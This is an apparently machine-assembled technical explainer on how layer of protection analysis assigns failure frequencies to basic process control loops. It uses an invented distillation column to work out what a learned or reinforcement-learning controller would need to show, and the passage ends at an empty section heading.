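# Initiating event frequencies for learned controllers in layer of protection analysis

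## How does layer of protection analysis treat a control system?

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for estimating how often a particular accident will happen at a chemical plant, refinery or similar installation, and for judging whether the plant has enough safeguards against it. An analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the event that sets off the accident by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it, then compares the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. Nearly all the numbers are powers of ten.

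Chemical companies developed the method during the 1990s. Before then, according to the first textbook on it, the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), project teams sometimes decided how many safeguards a process needed by emotional appeal or by who argued loudest and longest. In *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) think engineers have probably performed several million of these analyses since. Bridges and Dowell were among the 2001 book's principal authors, and much of the 2026 paper is a complaint about misuse of the method.

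A plant's basic process control system (BPCS) keeps pressures, temperatures, flows and levels at their targets during routine operation. LOPA treats it mainly as something that can fail.

### Scenarios, layers and the multiplication

LOPA analyzes scenarios, each of which pairs one cause with one consequence. The scenarios come from an earlier hazard study, commonly a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through the plant drawings section by section and asks what would follow if the pressure were too high, the flow reversed or the level too low. *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes how the analyst then takes a single pair from that study, assigns predefined values to its parts and compares the resulting risk with the company's criteria.

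The cause is the initiating event, and its frequency is expressed per year. Every later factor is a unitless probability. Bridges and his co-authors still find analysts who multiply two frequencies, which gives a result in "per year squared", a unit with no use in risk assessment.

Independent protection layers stand between the cause and the consequence. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines one as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario regardless of what started it or what the other layers do. A relief valve or an operator's response to an alarm can qualify if someone maintains, tests and audits it. Engineers measure a layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. They often quote the reciprocal, called the risk reduction factor, which is 100 for a layer that fails 1 time in 100.

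With those terms the whole calculation fits on one line:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

where each PFD is the probability of failure on demand of one layer. The multiplication is legitimate only because the layers are independent. If one blocked pipe can disable both a pressure sensor and a relief valve, the chance that both fail together is higher than the product of their separate chances, and the formula gives too low an answer. Where independence fails, Bridges and colleagues tell analysts to give up LOPA for that scenario and draw a fault tree or an event tree, which can represent shared causes explicitly.

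Some companies add further factors for the chance that a release ignites, that somebody is nearby, or that the person dies. Bridges and his co-authors distrust these factors because they have seen analysts add them to make an unwelcome result acceptable.

The last input is the tolerable frequency, which each company sets for itself. The 2001 textbook lists several forms: limits on the frequency of fatalities or fires, limits for releases of a given size, and rules about how many layers a scenario must have. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, reports that the offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the support structure or the escape ways, no more than once in 10,000 years. For a single hazardous event that could lead to such a loss, the usual limit is once in 100,000 years.

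### A worked example: the overpressured column

This section uses a hypothetical distillation column as an example, with invented but typical numbers. Steam boils a liquid mixture at the bottom, vapour rises through the column, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. A pressure control loop adjusts the flow of cooling water to the condenser. If the loop fails and closes the water valve, the vapour stops condensing, the pressure rises, and the column's shell may rupture.

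The loop fails in this way 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A separate pressure sensor sounds an alarm, and an operator who hears it should cut the steam. Together, the alarm and the operator's response fail 1 time in 10. If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve opens to a flare, and it fails 1 time in 100. The company tolerates 1 rupture from this cause in 100,000 years.

The loop fails 0.1 times per year. The operator prevents nine in ten of these failures from causing a rupture, which leaves 0.01 per year. The relief valve prevents a rupture in 99 of every 100 remaining cases, which leaves 0.0001 ruptures per year, or one in 10,000 years. This is ten times the frequency the company tolerates.

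To close the gap, the company can add a safety instrumented function, an automatic protective action with its own sensor, logic and final element, all in a safety system separate from the BPCS. Here it would measure the column pressure and shut a dedicated steam valve. With a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 (a risk reduction factor of 10), it would reduce the scenario's frequency to 0.00001 per year, which meets the target.

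Lundteigen works through a similar textbook case, in which the outlet valve of a separator vessel closes by mistake. With the existing safeguards, a dangerous overpressure was expected once in 833 years, against a target of once in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function with a failure probability of 0.05 lengthened the interval to 16,667 years. Lundteigen adds up the contributions of all the initiating events that lead to the same overpressure before comparing the total with the target. An analysis of a real column would need to do the same, since a failed cooling-water pump can cause overpressure as well as a failed control loop. The invented column example considers only one cause and sets a target for that cause alone.

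How much the safety function must do depends directly on the first number. Write f for the number of dangerous loop failures per year. The risk reduction factor that the column needs is then

f × 0.1 × 0.01 ÷ 0.00001 = 100 × f.

At f = 0.1, the safety function must reduce risk by a factor of 10. A loop that fails once a year needs a factor of 100, while one that fails once a century needs no safety function because the operator and the relief valve suffice. Underestimating the controller's failure frequency therefore weakens the specified protection by the same factor. An analyst who enters 0.1 for a loop that fails once a year will specify a safety function ten times too weak, and no later step in the calculation will reveal the mistake.

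The layers are open to the same kind of error. A layer's failure probability has to cover everything that can defeat it, including isolation valves and bypasses that may not appear on the drawings. Bridges and his co-authors describe company studies in which relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, while the block valve before or after them had been left shut about 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag saying to keep it open. The committee behind a later guideline book decided that a relief valve with such block valves must be assigned a failure probability of 0.1 until the site proves better control or fits something more reliable than a tag. For the invented column, this change alone would raise the required risk reduction factor from 10 to 100.

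### Safety integrity levels

Engineers grade safety instrumented functions in four bands called safety integrity levels (SIL). The process industry takes these bands from the international standard IEC 61511. The bands below are from its 2003 text, as reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003). A 2016 edition has replaced that text, but the same bands appear in Lundteigen's current material. There are two scales because protective functions can work in two different ways.

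| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour | The same, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 0.009 to 0.09 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 0.0009 to 0.009 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 0.00009 to 0.0009 |
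| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 0.000009 to 0.00009 |

The low-demand scale suits a function that stands by and has to act less than once a year on average. Such a function can fail without anyone noticing, and the failure matters only if a demand comes before the next test finds it. For a simple device that fails at a constant rate λ and is tested at intervals of T, the probability of failure on demand is roughly λ × T ÷ 2. A function tested once a year can therefore fail dangerously about once in five years and still achieve a probability of 0.1. Ordinary equipment can reduce the frequency of an accident by a factor of ten because the accident happens only if the equipment has failed when something else also fails.

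A function that operates continuously has no such protection. Under the standard's definition of continuous mode, a dangerous failure creates a potential hazard without any further failure, unless someone acts to prevent it. It is therefore sensible to measure dangerous failures as a rate. Lundteigen's material also places functions with at least one demand a year on this rate-based scale.

The added function on the column needs a risk reduction factor of 10, which is exactly the lower limit of SIL 1. Lundteigen takes the stricter side for borderline values, so the company would order a SIL 1 function and aim for a failure probability somewhat under 0.1. By the same practice, a loop that failed once a year would call for SIL 2. Moving from SIL 1 to SIL 2 takes more than a better valve, because a SIL also sets how much redundancy the hardware must have and how strictly engineers must write,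 check and document the software. These requirements exist partly because the failure probabilities leave out some kinds of failure, mainly systematic failures, which come from faults in design, software or procedure. According to the standard, engineers can assess many of their causes only qualitatively.

### The two roles of the control system

The standard defines a BPCS as a system that takes signals from the process and from operators and makes the plant run as desired, but performs no safety function with a claimed SIL of 1 or higher. It is therefore the only important automation in the plant that doesn't have to be built to safety standards. A BPCS can appear in two places in a LOPA table.

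In the column scenario, the initiating event is a failure of the pressure control loop. Analysts usually assign this failure a frequency of 0.1 per year. Under the standard, they cannot assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 0.09 per year, for a control system that was not built to its rules. That limit is the upper end of SIL 1 on the continuous scale.

In a different scenario, the same loop may help. If the steam supply surges and boils the column too hard, a working pressure loop detects the rise in pressure and opens the cooling-water valve, which may be enough to prevent the rupture. Lundteigen's LOPA table has a column for this contribution, where the analyst can enter a value no lower than 0.1. If the control system caused the event, or could do nothing useful about it, the entry is 1, meaning no credit. The limit is 0.1 because a control system cannot be credited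 with being more reliable than the weakest device that would qualify as a safety function.

A control loop cannot protect the plant from its own failure. For the hypothetical column, failure of the pressure loop is therefore counted as the initiating event, at 0.1 per year, and the loop gets no credit as a protection layer.

LOPA also has no entry for control performance. A controller that holds the pressure steadier or saves steam does not improve the result unless somebody can show that it fails less often or that it stops scenarios that have other causes. This is awkward for anyone proposing a learned controller, since better performance is usually the reason for wanting one.

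### What a learned controller replaces

In a conventional loop, a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller nearly always calculates the valve setting from the measurement. It adds the error between the measured value and the target, the accumulated error, and the error's rate of change, using weights that an engineer has tuned, so a few constants describe it completely.

A learned controller is one whose mapping from measurements to actions, called the policy, comes from training. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) writes the policy as π. At each time step, the policy receives the state of the process, such as a temperature and a concentration, and returns a control input, such as a coolant flow or a valve position. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, usually on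 a simulator at first, and adjusts the policy to reduce a running penalty, such as one for deviation from the target or energy use. The policy is often a neural network, with many more adjustable numbers than a PID controller and no line of code that an engineer could identify as the pressure rule.

Researchers have tested learned controllers on distillation columns for some time. In a tutorial example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), a trained controller sets the boilup and reflux rates (how much vapour goes up the column and how much condensed liquid comes back down) on a simulated, linearised column. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (2024) uses a nonlinear column model with 50 states and a network that turns a selection of noisy measurements directly into control actions.

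Many systems described as learned control keep the PID controller. Bloor and colleagues observe that much of the work on basic control loops tries to augment the PID controller, either by tuning it or by building its structure into the network. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the trained network picks an operating recipe and the PID parameters, and conventional logic handles the rest. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a framework in which a language model works even further from the valve, as the operator of a simulated reactor and distillation unit. The model can change permitted targets and start equipment, but it cannot override the protective logic, and the regulatory controllers, alarms and safety system stay in place beneath it.

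The simplest case for LOPA is a policy that directly controls the valve. On the invented column, a trained network would calculate the cooling-water valve's position from the pressure reading. The pressure sensor would stay, along with the wiring, the input and output cards, the valve, the power supply, the compressed air that moves the valve, and the people who calibrate the sensor and choose the target. All of these are inside the loop boundary, which encloses everything whose failure counts as failure of the loop, and they would continue to fail as before.

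The failure frequency of the new loop is then roughly the old contribution from hardware and people plus whatever the policy adds. The total cannot fall below what the sensor, the valve and the rest contribute, and a flawed policy can raise it greatly, with no upper limit. The same applies to arrangements that keep the PID controller, because a policy can make the loop fail by writing bad tuning constants or a bad target into a sound PID controller.

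### How precise the numbers are

LOPA is coarse by design. Bridges et al. put the uncertainty of any single input, whether an initiating frequency or a failure probability, at about a factor of ten in either direction. They recommend that analysts write a result in the form 10⁻⁴±¹, with no further precision.

The true uncertainty may be larger, because a product of three uncertain factors is as certain as its worst factor only if the errors happen to cancel. If the three errors on the column were independent, combining them by the usual rule would give an uncertainty of about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. But they may well not be independent. Bridges and his co-authors point out that the same management looks after the loop, the alarm and the relief valve, so where maintenance is poor all three figures drift the same way. In the worst case, the loop fails once a year, the operator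 always misses the alarm and the relief valve sticks 1 time in 10. The column then ruptures once in ten years, rather than the once in 10,000 years given in the table.

They cite the nuclear industry as a warning. Licensing studies for power reactors estimate the chance of a core meltdown at about one in a million per reactor-year. They count five published meltdowns in roughly 9,000 reactor-years of operation, or about 6 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The comparison is rough because it pools reactors of very different design and regulation, but that alone is unlikely to explain a discrepancy of several hundredfold. They conclude that a calculated risk below 1 in 10,000 per year has no real support.

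Taken literally, that would rule out the column's target of 1 in 100,000, which is a common one. Their other advice, to trust LOPA for comparing alternatives but be sceptical of the absolute figures, is more workable. The method can support a claim that a design misses the company's criterion by a factor of about ten, but not a claim that the column will rupture once in 10,000 years.

Because of this coarseness, an analyst needs to know how often a learned controller's loop fails only to the nearest power of ten, such as once in ten years, once a year, or once a month. Showing that the loop fails 30% less often than it did under the previous PID controller, 0.07 times a year instead of 0.1, would not change the LOPA table.

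## Where does the figure of once in ten years come from, and does it cover a learned policy?

Analysts usually copy the figure of 0.1 per year for a failed control loop from a company table rather than calculate it. The company chose that figure partly to comply with one sentence in clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the corresponding American committee since 1994, thinks this clause probably draws more complaints than any other in the standard.

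### A limit on what analysts may assume

Under clause 8.2.2, an analyst may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary BPCS. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 0.0876 failures, or one in about 11.4 years. Companies round the rate up to 0.1 per year, which is slightly conservative.

The limit covers only dangerous failures. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guidance on the first edition (IEC, 2003) applies it to failures "in relation to a particular hazard". For a rupture on the invented column, a loop failure that closes the cooling-water valve counts towards the limit, but one that leaves the valve wide open doesn't, even though it wastes water and may spoil the product.

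The same guidance explains the choice of 10⁻⁵. SIL 1 begins at that rate, so claiming a lower one would place an ordinary control loop among the functions that engineers have to build to the standard. The IEC did not want people to put that much confidence in a system that had not been built to it. The limit therefore comes from the SIL table, and the guidance cites no count of failed control loops to support it.

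Marszal gives this reason too, arguing that a company that claims a better rate is claiming to own a SIL 1 safety-critical controller and must then design, operate, test and document the loop as one. His other reason is that plants generally let staff alter a control loop without management of change, the formal review they require for other modifications. Somebody may put a controller in manual, for example, which leaves the loop unable to respond to a process upset. Failure statistics for transmitters and valves don't include such events.

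It is less clear whether good evidence can justify claiming a rate below the limit. Marszal emphasizes the word "assumed". In his reading, the company's 0.1 is a generic value chosen without examining the particular loop. He would let a company prove a lower value through detailed analysis, though the work might end with building the loop to a SIL target. The IEC's 2003 guidance is stricter, since it allows a lower claim only for a system that meets the standard's requirements. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also sets 10⁻⁵ per hour as the lowest rate a company may claim for an ordinary process control system. According to HSE's *Control systems*, a system that needs a lower rate to make the risk tolerable is safety-related. A designer would be wise to plan on the strict reading, under which operating data alone cannot justify a rate below about 0.09 per year for an ordinary loop.

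A learned controller has the same limit, because a network that sets the cooling-water valve does the same job as the PID controller it replaces and is still part of the basic process control system (BPCS).

### Is 0.1 too pessimistic?

Marszal believes the figure of once in ten years is conservative, at least for hardware. At that rate, a plant with 100 control loops, which he considers very small, would have ten loop failures a year and would shut down about once a month. Most plants don't shut down that often. He suggests that 0.1 per year is closer to a 90% or 99% confidence limit than to a best estimate.

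His arithmetic depends on failures being visible, and many are not. Bridges and colleagues have met plant staff who are sure that their equipment is more reliable than the published figures, and they describe three ways such staff undercount failures. Staff may leave out components that belong inside the loop boundary, ignore failures that someone corrected before any harm followed, or rely on a loop that has not run long enough to give a meaningful rate. For example, an operator who notices the column pressure rising, switches to manual and frees a sticking valve has corrected a loop failure that may not appear in any record.

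The two positions are closer than they look. Marszal's criticism is about random hardware failures, while Bridges and his co-authors count everything inside the boundary, including bypasses and human error. The sensor, valve and electronics could well fail much less often than once in ten years, with bypasses and human error bringing the total back up to about that rate. Marszal defends using 0.1 because, he argues, it has to account for human failures.

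The look-up values also span a wide range. GE Vernova's *Initiating Events*, a page from a software manual, lists 0.01, 1 and 0.1 for failure of a BPCS instrument loop, evidently the low end, the high end and the default. A loop that fails once a year is therefore within the range that practitioners regard as ordinary. Look-up values can also be wrong. The 2001 textbook's example table gave 0.001 for the failure probability of a relief valve, but Bridges and his co-authors report that the committee for the 2015 guidelines later concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely.

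### What a site must show before it uses the figure

Clause 8.2.2 limits how low a failure frequency an analyst can enter. It does not guarantee that any controller, conventional or learned, fails as rarely as 0.1 times per year. Even if a controller failed every week, the analyst would comply with the clause by entering 52 failures per year.

Bridges and his co-authors say that an initiating event frequency must be defensible for the site that uses it. The site must maintain its equipment well enough to sustain the value, check the value against its own records and have those records audited. They see many organisations skip these steps and take a number from a handbook, although local conditions often matter more than the type of component. In their example, a relief valve in clean gas has a very different reliability from one in acid service. A site can't use the handbook value if its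 own data are worse, and it must defend any value better than the published one statistically and in writing.

HSE accepts three kinds of support for a control system's failure rate: operating experience with the system in a similar application, a reliability analysis, or data from industry databases. A company with a conventional pressure loop can usually offer all three. A company with a new learned policy has no operating experience with it, and databases of transmitter and valve failures don't cover it. An ordinary reliability analysis combines component failure rates, so it would need the policy's failure rate, which is unknown. HSE also advises companies to treat the use of a learning system for direct process control as novel and to assess its risks accordingly. The dated references on the page stop at 1996, so the advice long predates modern reinforcement learning, but the reason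 for it still holds.

The duty to check continues after start-up. The 2003 text of the standard (IEC, 2003) requires procedures for comparing the actual demand rate on the safety functions with the rate assumed in the risk assessment. Summers points out in *Measuring the Reliability of Safety Controls, Alarms, and Interlocks* that a plant must also use its maintenance records to prove that these devices meet the assumptions, and that failures can become more frequent as equipment ages. Although a learned policy does not wear out, the column it controls does, and a condenser that has fouled for five years may no longer behave like the one in the training simulator.

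Failure records can quickly show that 0.1 per year is too low. At that rate, a loop would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of two or more dangerous failures in its first year, so a site that saw two should stop using the figure. Confirming the rate takes much longer, because a single loop would be expected to fail only twice in 20 years.

Bridges and his co-authors also want sites to treat initiating events as critical features, with inspections and periodic calibration of the control loops. Engineers know how to calibrate a pressure transmitter, but it is much less settled how to do the equivalent for a policy. At a minimum, the site would need to know which version is running and repeat its checks whenever someone retrains the policy or alters the column.

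### Which part of the experience carries over

When a trained network replaces the PID calculation on the column, most of what the industry knows about the sensor, the cards and the valve still applies. The sensor and the valve also cause most of the loop's failures. According to *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure*, a conference abstract that appeals to industry experience, the logic solver (the computer between the sensor and the valve) fails at least a hundred times less often than either of them. This fits an observation in the IEC's guidance that control systems sometimes have duplicate processors, but sensors and valves usually have no backup.

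That ratio implies that the customary 0.1 per year includes only about 0.001 for the computer. A conventional loop needs little additional allowance for errors in the calculation, because the PID formula is short, plants everywhere have used it for decades, and only its settings are specific to the column. A learned policy replaces the formula but doesn't have that record of use. An analyst who keeps 0.1 without adding an allowance for the policy is assuming that the network almost never gets the valve position dangerously wrong.

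A hardware database could not reveal such an error, because the computer would be running perfectly while it calculated the wrong valve position. This is a systematic failure, which under the IEC's definition can be eliminated only by changing the design, the procedures or something similar. If the network wrongly closes the water valve at some unusual combination of readings, it will do so again the next time those readings occur, even on a new processor. Any yearly frequency for such a failure would depend on how often the column meets those conditions.

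The hardware record also applies only under certain conditions. A policy that makes a small correction every second may work the valve much harder than the PID controller did. The point that Bridges and his co-authors make about relief valves in different services applies here, so a failure rate from gently used valves is poor evidence for one that moves constantly.

The human contribution changes more. People will still miscalibrate the sensor, choose bad targets and leave equipment in bypass. Instead of mistuning the PID controller, they may train the network on a faulty simulator or penalise the wrong thing. Operators who have watched PID loops for years can often tell when one is misbehaving, but they may not be as quick with a network. Retraining makes Marszal's worry about uncontrolled changes more serious, because loading a retrained network can change the response to every reading,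 while altering a tuning constant changes one number in a known formula.

### The failure budget

A failure of the hardware, the people or the policy alone can disable the loop, so the 0.1 per year has to cover all three. The table divides this total for the invented column, using illustrative frequencies.

| Contribution | Dangerous failures per year | Does experience with the old loop apply? |
|---|---|---|
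| Pressure sensor and its connections | 0.015 | Yes |
| Valve, actuator and air supply | 0.020 | Yes, if the valve moves about as much as before |
| Processor, input and output cards | under 0.001 | Yes |
| Calibration, targets, bypasses, manual operation | 0.015 | Partly |
| Total before the policy | about 0.05 | |
| Left for the policy, if the loop is to stay at 0.1 | about 0.05 | No |

To keep the loop at 0.1 dangerous failures per year, the company must therefore be able to argue that the policy causes no more than one every 20 years.

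More reliable hardware raises the policy's allowable failure rate only a little, and never above the limit of 0.1 per year for the whole loop. If Marszal is right and the rest of the loop fails just once in 100 years, the policy can fail at a rate of 0.09 per year, or once in about 11 years. At the other end of the range in GE Vernova's table, the loop fails once a year even without a policy, which already exceeds the limit.

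The figure of 0.1 per year is pessimistic for hardware, but part of that margin is there to cover human error and uncontrolled changes, and a learned controller is likely to bring more changes of that kind. A company that wants to use the margin to cover the policy as well should first show, from its own records, that the margin exists.

Overspending leads directly to a stronger safety function. The column needs a risk reduction factor of 100 times the loop's failure frequency, so with 0.05 already used, the requirement is

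risk reduction factor = 5 + 100 × policy failures per year.

A policy that fails once in 20 years leaves the factor at 10. One that fails once in two years raises it to 55, and one that fails once a year raises it to 105, which requires SIL 2.

Rounding can hide some of this. A policy that fails once in four years brings the loop to 0.3 per year, and the nearest power of ten is still 0.1. An analyst who enters 0.1 and specifies a factor of 10 will have a column that ruptures three times as often as the company tolerates. LOPA's inputs are uncertain by more than a factor of three, but here the analyst knows in advance that the error is on the unsafe side. It is safer to round up to 1 and pay for the SIL 2 function.

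## What counts as a failure of a learned controller, and how can it have a rate?

Hardware and people account for about 0.05 dangerous failures a year in the column's failure budget, which leaves about 0.05 for the policy. To check a policy against that allowance, an analyst needs a rule for which events to count.

In LOPA, a learned controller fails when its action or inaction drives the plant towards the scenario's consequence, which for the invented column is a rupture. Closing the cooling-water valve counts as a failure, and so does leaving it nearly shut while the pressure climbs. Poor economic performance doesn't count, and a very profitable policy can still have a high failure frequency in this scenario.

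STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard-study method that examines control actions instead of broken parts, has a checklist for the less obvious cases. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a version in which the analyst asks what would happen if an action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. An engineer who checked only whether each valve position looked reasonable would not notice if the column's policy opened the valve by the right amount but two minutes late, or cut the water during a shutdown before the operator had cut the steam.

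A policy's failure to act can be counted twice in the LOPA table. For example, if the steam supply surges and the policy doesn't respond, the surge may already have its own row. If so, the analyst should account for the missed response in that row by giving the loop no credit, and leave it out of the count of loop failures.

The site also needs a rule for events that ended without harm. A workable rule is to count an event if the pressure would have reached a dangerous level without any response from the alarm, the operator or the safety equipment. LOPA already credits the operator with stopping nine in ten loop failures. If a site leaves those nine out of its records and then applies the credit, it counts the operator's effect twice and calculates a rupture frequency ten times too low.

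### How a policy goes wrong

A HAZOP team looks for failures by combining guide words such as "no" and "more" with quantities such as flow. This is harder for a learned component. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, attributes the difficulty to opaque decision-making and the lack of a specification for what the component should do. Without a specification, the team cannot tell what counts as a deviation.

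*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for use at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the layers inside the network. It adds guide words such as "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed". In its case study of an underwater vehicle, an erratic path can result from lost camera data, and poor accuracy can result from human errors in labelling the training images. A team studying the column could use the same levels to trace a late valve movement back to a simulator that modelled the condenser as perfectly clean. The method identifies causes and remedies. The paper also sketches a way to attach probabilities, but the values it gives are only illustrative.

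One likely cause of a wrong action is an unfamiliar state. A network returns a valve position for any set of readings, whether or not anything similar occurred in training. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one way that position can be badly wrong. Many algorithms train a second network to estimate how well each action will turn out, then adjust the policy to favour actions with high estimates. If an estimate is too high by accident, the policy quickly shifts towards the overrated action. Some newer algorithms reduce the problem, for example by using the lower of two estimates. Errors are still most likely to remain where training had few examples to correct them.

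Faulty sensors are a familiar cause of failure. A PID controller will also close the water valve if its pressure reading sticks low, and the hardware part of the budget already covers that case. But a learned policy may use many more readings than a PID controller. If it uses ten instruments that each fail 0.015 times a year, and a fault in any one can produce a dangerous action, sensor faults alone contribute 0.15 failures a year, more than the allowance for the whole loop. Extra readings can also help if the policy has learned to cope when one disagrees with the rest, but the company would have to show that it has.

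Some failures consist of a series of actions that each look sensible. If the policy reacts again before its last valve movement has taken effect, it may open the valve too far, then close it too far, with larger swings each time. Badly tuned PID loops oscillate too, but engineers have standard calculations for how close a PID loop is to oscillating. Those calculations are much harder for a neural network.

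A policy may also do exactly what its training rewarded. Devarakonda and colleagues note that the reward can depend on cost, deviation from the target and safety, among other things. If the reward for saving cooling water exceeds the penalty for high pressure, training will favour high pressure. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* describes a process optimizer that meets its targets and breaks no rule while it erodes the plant's safety margins. Such a policy can put more demands on the trip system even if an analyst would call none of its actions a fault. Its behaviour counts as a failure here only when the policy itself pushes the pressure towards rupture.

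Even a policy that never changes can go out of date. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the training data no longer resemble the data the plant produces, as when the column starts receiving feed from a new supplier. In model drift, the model no longer represents the process faithfully, as when the condenser fouls and a given valve opening removes less heat.

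Retraining is the usual fix for drift, but the regulators warn that it can introduce new faults, such as overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data). Suppose a site retrains every month, and 1 update in 50 causes a dangerous failure before anyone notices the fault. Retraining then adds 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 failures a year, nearly five times the policy's allowance.

An attacker could cause any of these actions deliberately. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) treats security failures of the control system as an initiating event separate from physical faults. Wrong decisions by a policy should also be a separate initiating event, because the evidence for their frequency comes from different sources.

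### The policy's position in the control system

The events that a wrong decision can start depend on what the policy is allowed to change. Koelemij (2026), in *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, argues that risk comes more from authority than from capability, and describes a spectrum from advice to direct control. Four positions on that spectrum matter for the column.

| Position | What the policy changes | Initiating events it can add |
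|---|---|---|
| Advises the operator | Nothing directly | The operator closes the water valve, raises the pressure target or postpones maintenance on bad advice |
| Tunes the PID controller | Tuning constants | The loop oscillates, or responds too slowly to the next upset |
| Writes setpoints | The pressure target, and perhaps targets for other loops | The PID controller holds the column accurately at a dangerous pressure |
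| Moves the valve | The valve position | The valve closes, fails to open, or swings back and forth |

Koelemij points out that advice shapes what operators do, even when a person makes the final decision. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give an example in which an AI system analyzes maintenance records and recommends doing less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip shuts down the reactor, and the reactor's protection system has to act more often than it should. In LOPA terms, the AI system has raised an initiating event frequency without controlling any equipment. On the column, bad advice would mostly appear as more frequent operator errors, which analysts list separately from loop failures.

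Bad tuning can stay hidden for months because a PID controller with sluggish constants works well enough in steady conditions and fails when the feed changes suddenly. The date of the failure is therefore little help in dating the bad decision. A wrong setpoint takes effect sooner and can start several scenarios at once if the policy writes setpoints for several loops.

The position also affects the next layer. The nuclear regulators observe that people may have less time to respond as an AI system becomes more autonomous. The analysis credits the column's operator with stopping nine failures in ten, which assumes enough time to hear the alarm, work out the cause and cut the steam. That time may be shorter when the controller moves the valve itself, because a bad movement takes effect at once, while bad advice usually has no effect until somebody acts on it.

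### How can a fixed program have a failure rate?

A frozen policy always returns the same valve position for the same readings and internal memory. (Some algorithms produce policies that choose partly at random, but a company can switch the randomness off.) The policy's failures are therefore systematic, and an engineer might reasonably object that giving it a rate of "0.05 failures a year" is meaningless.

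Software engineers answered this objection long before anyone proposed neural networks for process control, and Zhao (2026) restates their answer in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. The program is fixed, but the assessor is uncertain about which conditions trigger a failure and which conditions the program will meet next. The operational profile gives the probability of each condition in actual use.

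Zhao's formula gives the probability that a program fails on one demand. Multiplying it by the number of situations a year turns it into a frequency for a controller:

policy failures per year = N × Σ P(x) × F(x)

N is the number of operating situations, such as product changes, that the policy handles each year. P(x) is the probability that any one of them is situation x. F(x) is 1 if the policy drives the column towards rupture in situation x and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of P(x)F(x) over all situations is the probability that the policy fails in the next one. Because the policy is deterministic, F(x) is fixed for each situation, and the failure rate comes from the random variation, described by P, in which situations occur.

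Suppose the column changes product 50 times a year, and the policy has a 0.002 chance of failing at each change. The policy then fails 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Hardware and people cause another 0.05 failures a year, so the loop fails 0.15 times a year, and the safety function needs a risk reduction factor of 15 instead of 10. To stay within its allowance, the policy could have at most a 0.001 chance of failing at each change. Failures during start-ups and upsets would add to the policy's rate.

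The chance of 0.002 can arise in different ways. The policy might fail during a rare combination of hot weather and light feed, which could coincide with any of the changes. Or it might always mishandle one particular product, which the company makes once in ten years, or once in 500 changes. Both give 0.1 failures a year. But if a new customer orders that product every month, the frequency rises to 12 a year, even though the network is the same. A sister plant that never makes the product could run the same policy with no failures from this cause.

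The frequency therefore depends on the policy, the plant and the operational profile, so a supplier can't list it on a data sheet the way the maker of a pressure transmitter might list a failure rate.

The number of known faults is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites an older study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent only 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. For the column, finding and fixing 100 strange responses to impossible readings may lower the failure rate less than fixing the response to the most common product change.

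How finely the analyst divides up the situations also matters. "Change from product A to product B" is one entry in the operational profile, but each actual change has its own feed temperature, sensor noise and starting pressure. Zhao notes that an AI model can give different results for images that look the same to a person, so a single typical example can't establish the risk of a whole class. Likewise, the company can't infer much about the next fifty real changes from A to B from one successful simulation.

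The objection is right that these failures don't behave like random breakdowns. They can cluster, because a week of hot weather may recreate the triggering conditions every day until someone intervenes. A yearly average works in LOPA's calculations, but it doesn't show how many failures might follow the first.

An assessor also has to find the formula's inputs. Plant records can show how often products change, but F is mostly unknown for a large network. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) applied the same reasoning to image classifiers, where a label can show whether each answer was right. For a controller, the assessor has to follow the plant's response for some time before knowing whether an action was dangerous. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Their statement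 is compatible with Zhao's formula, which only defines the quantity an assessor would have to estimate.

### When the estimate stops being valid

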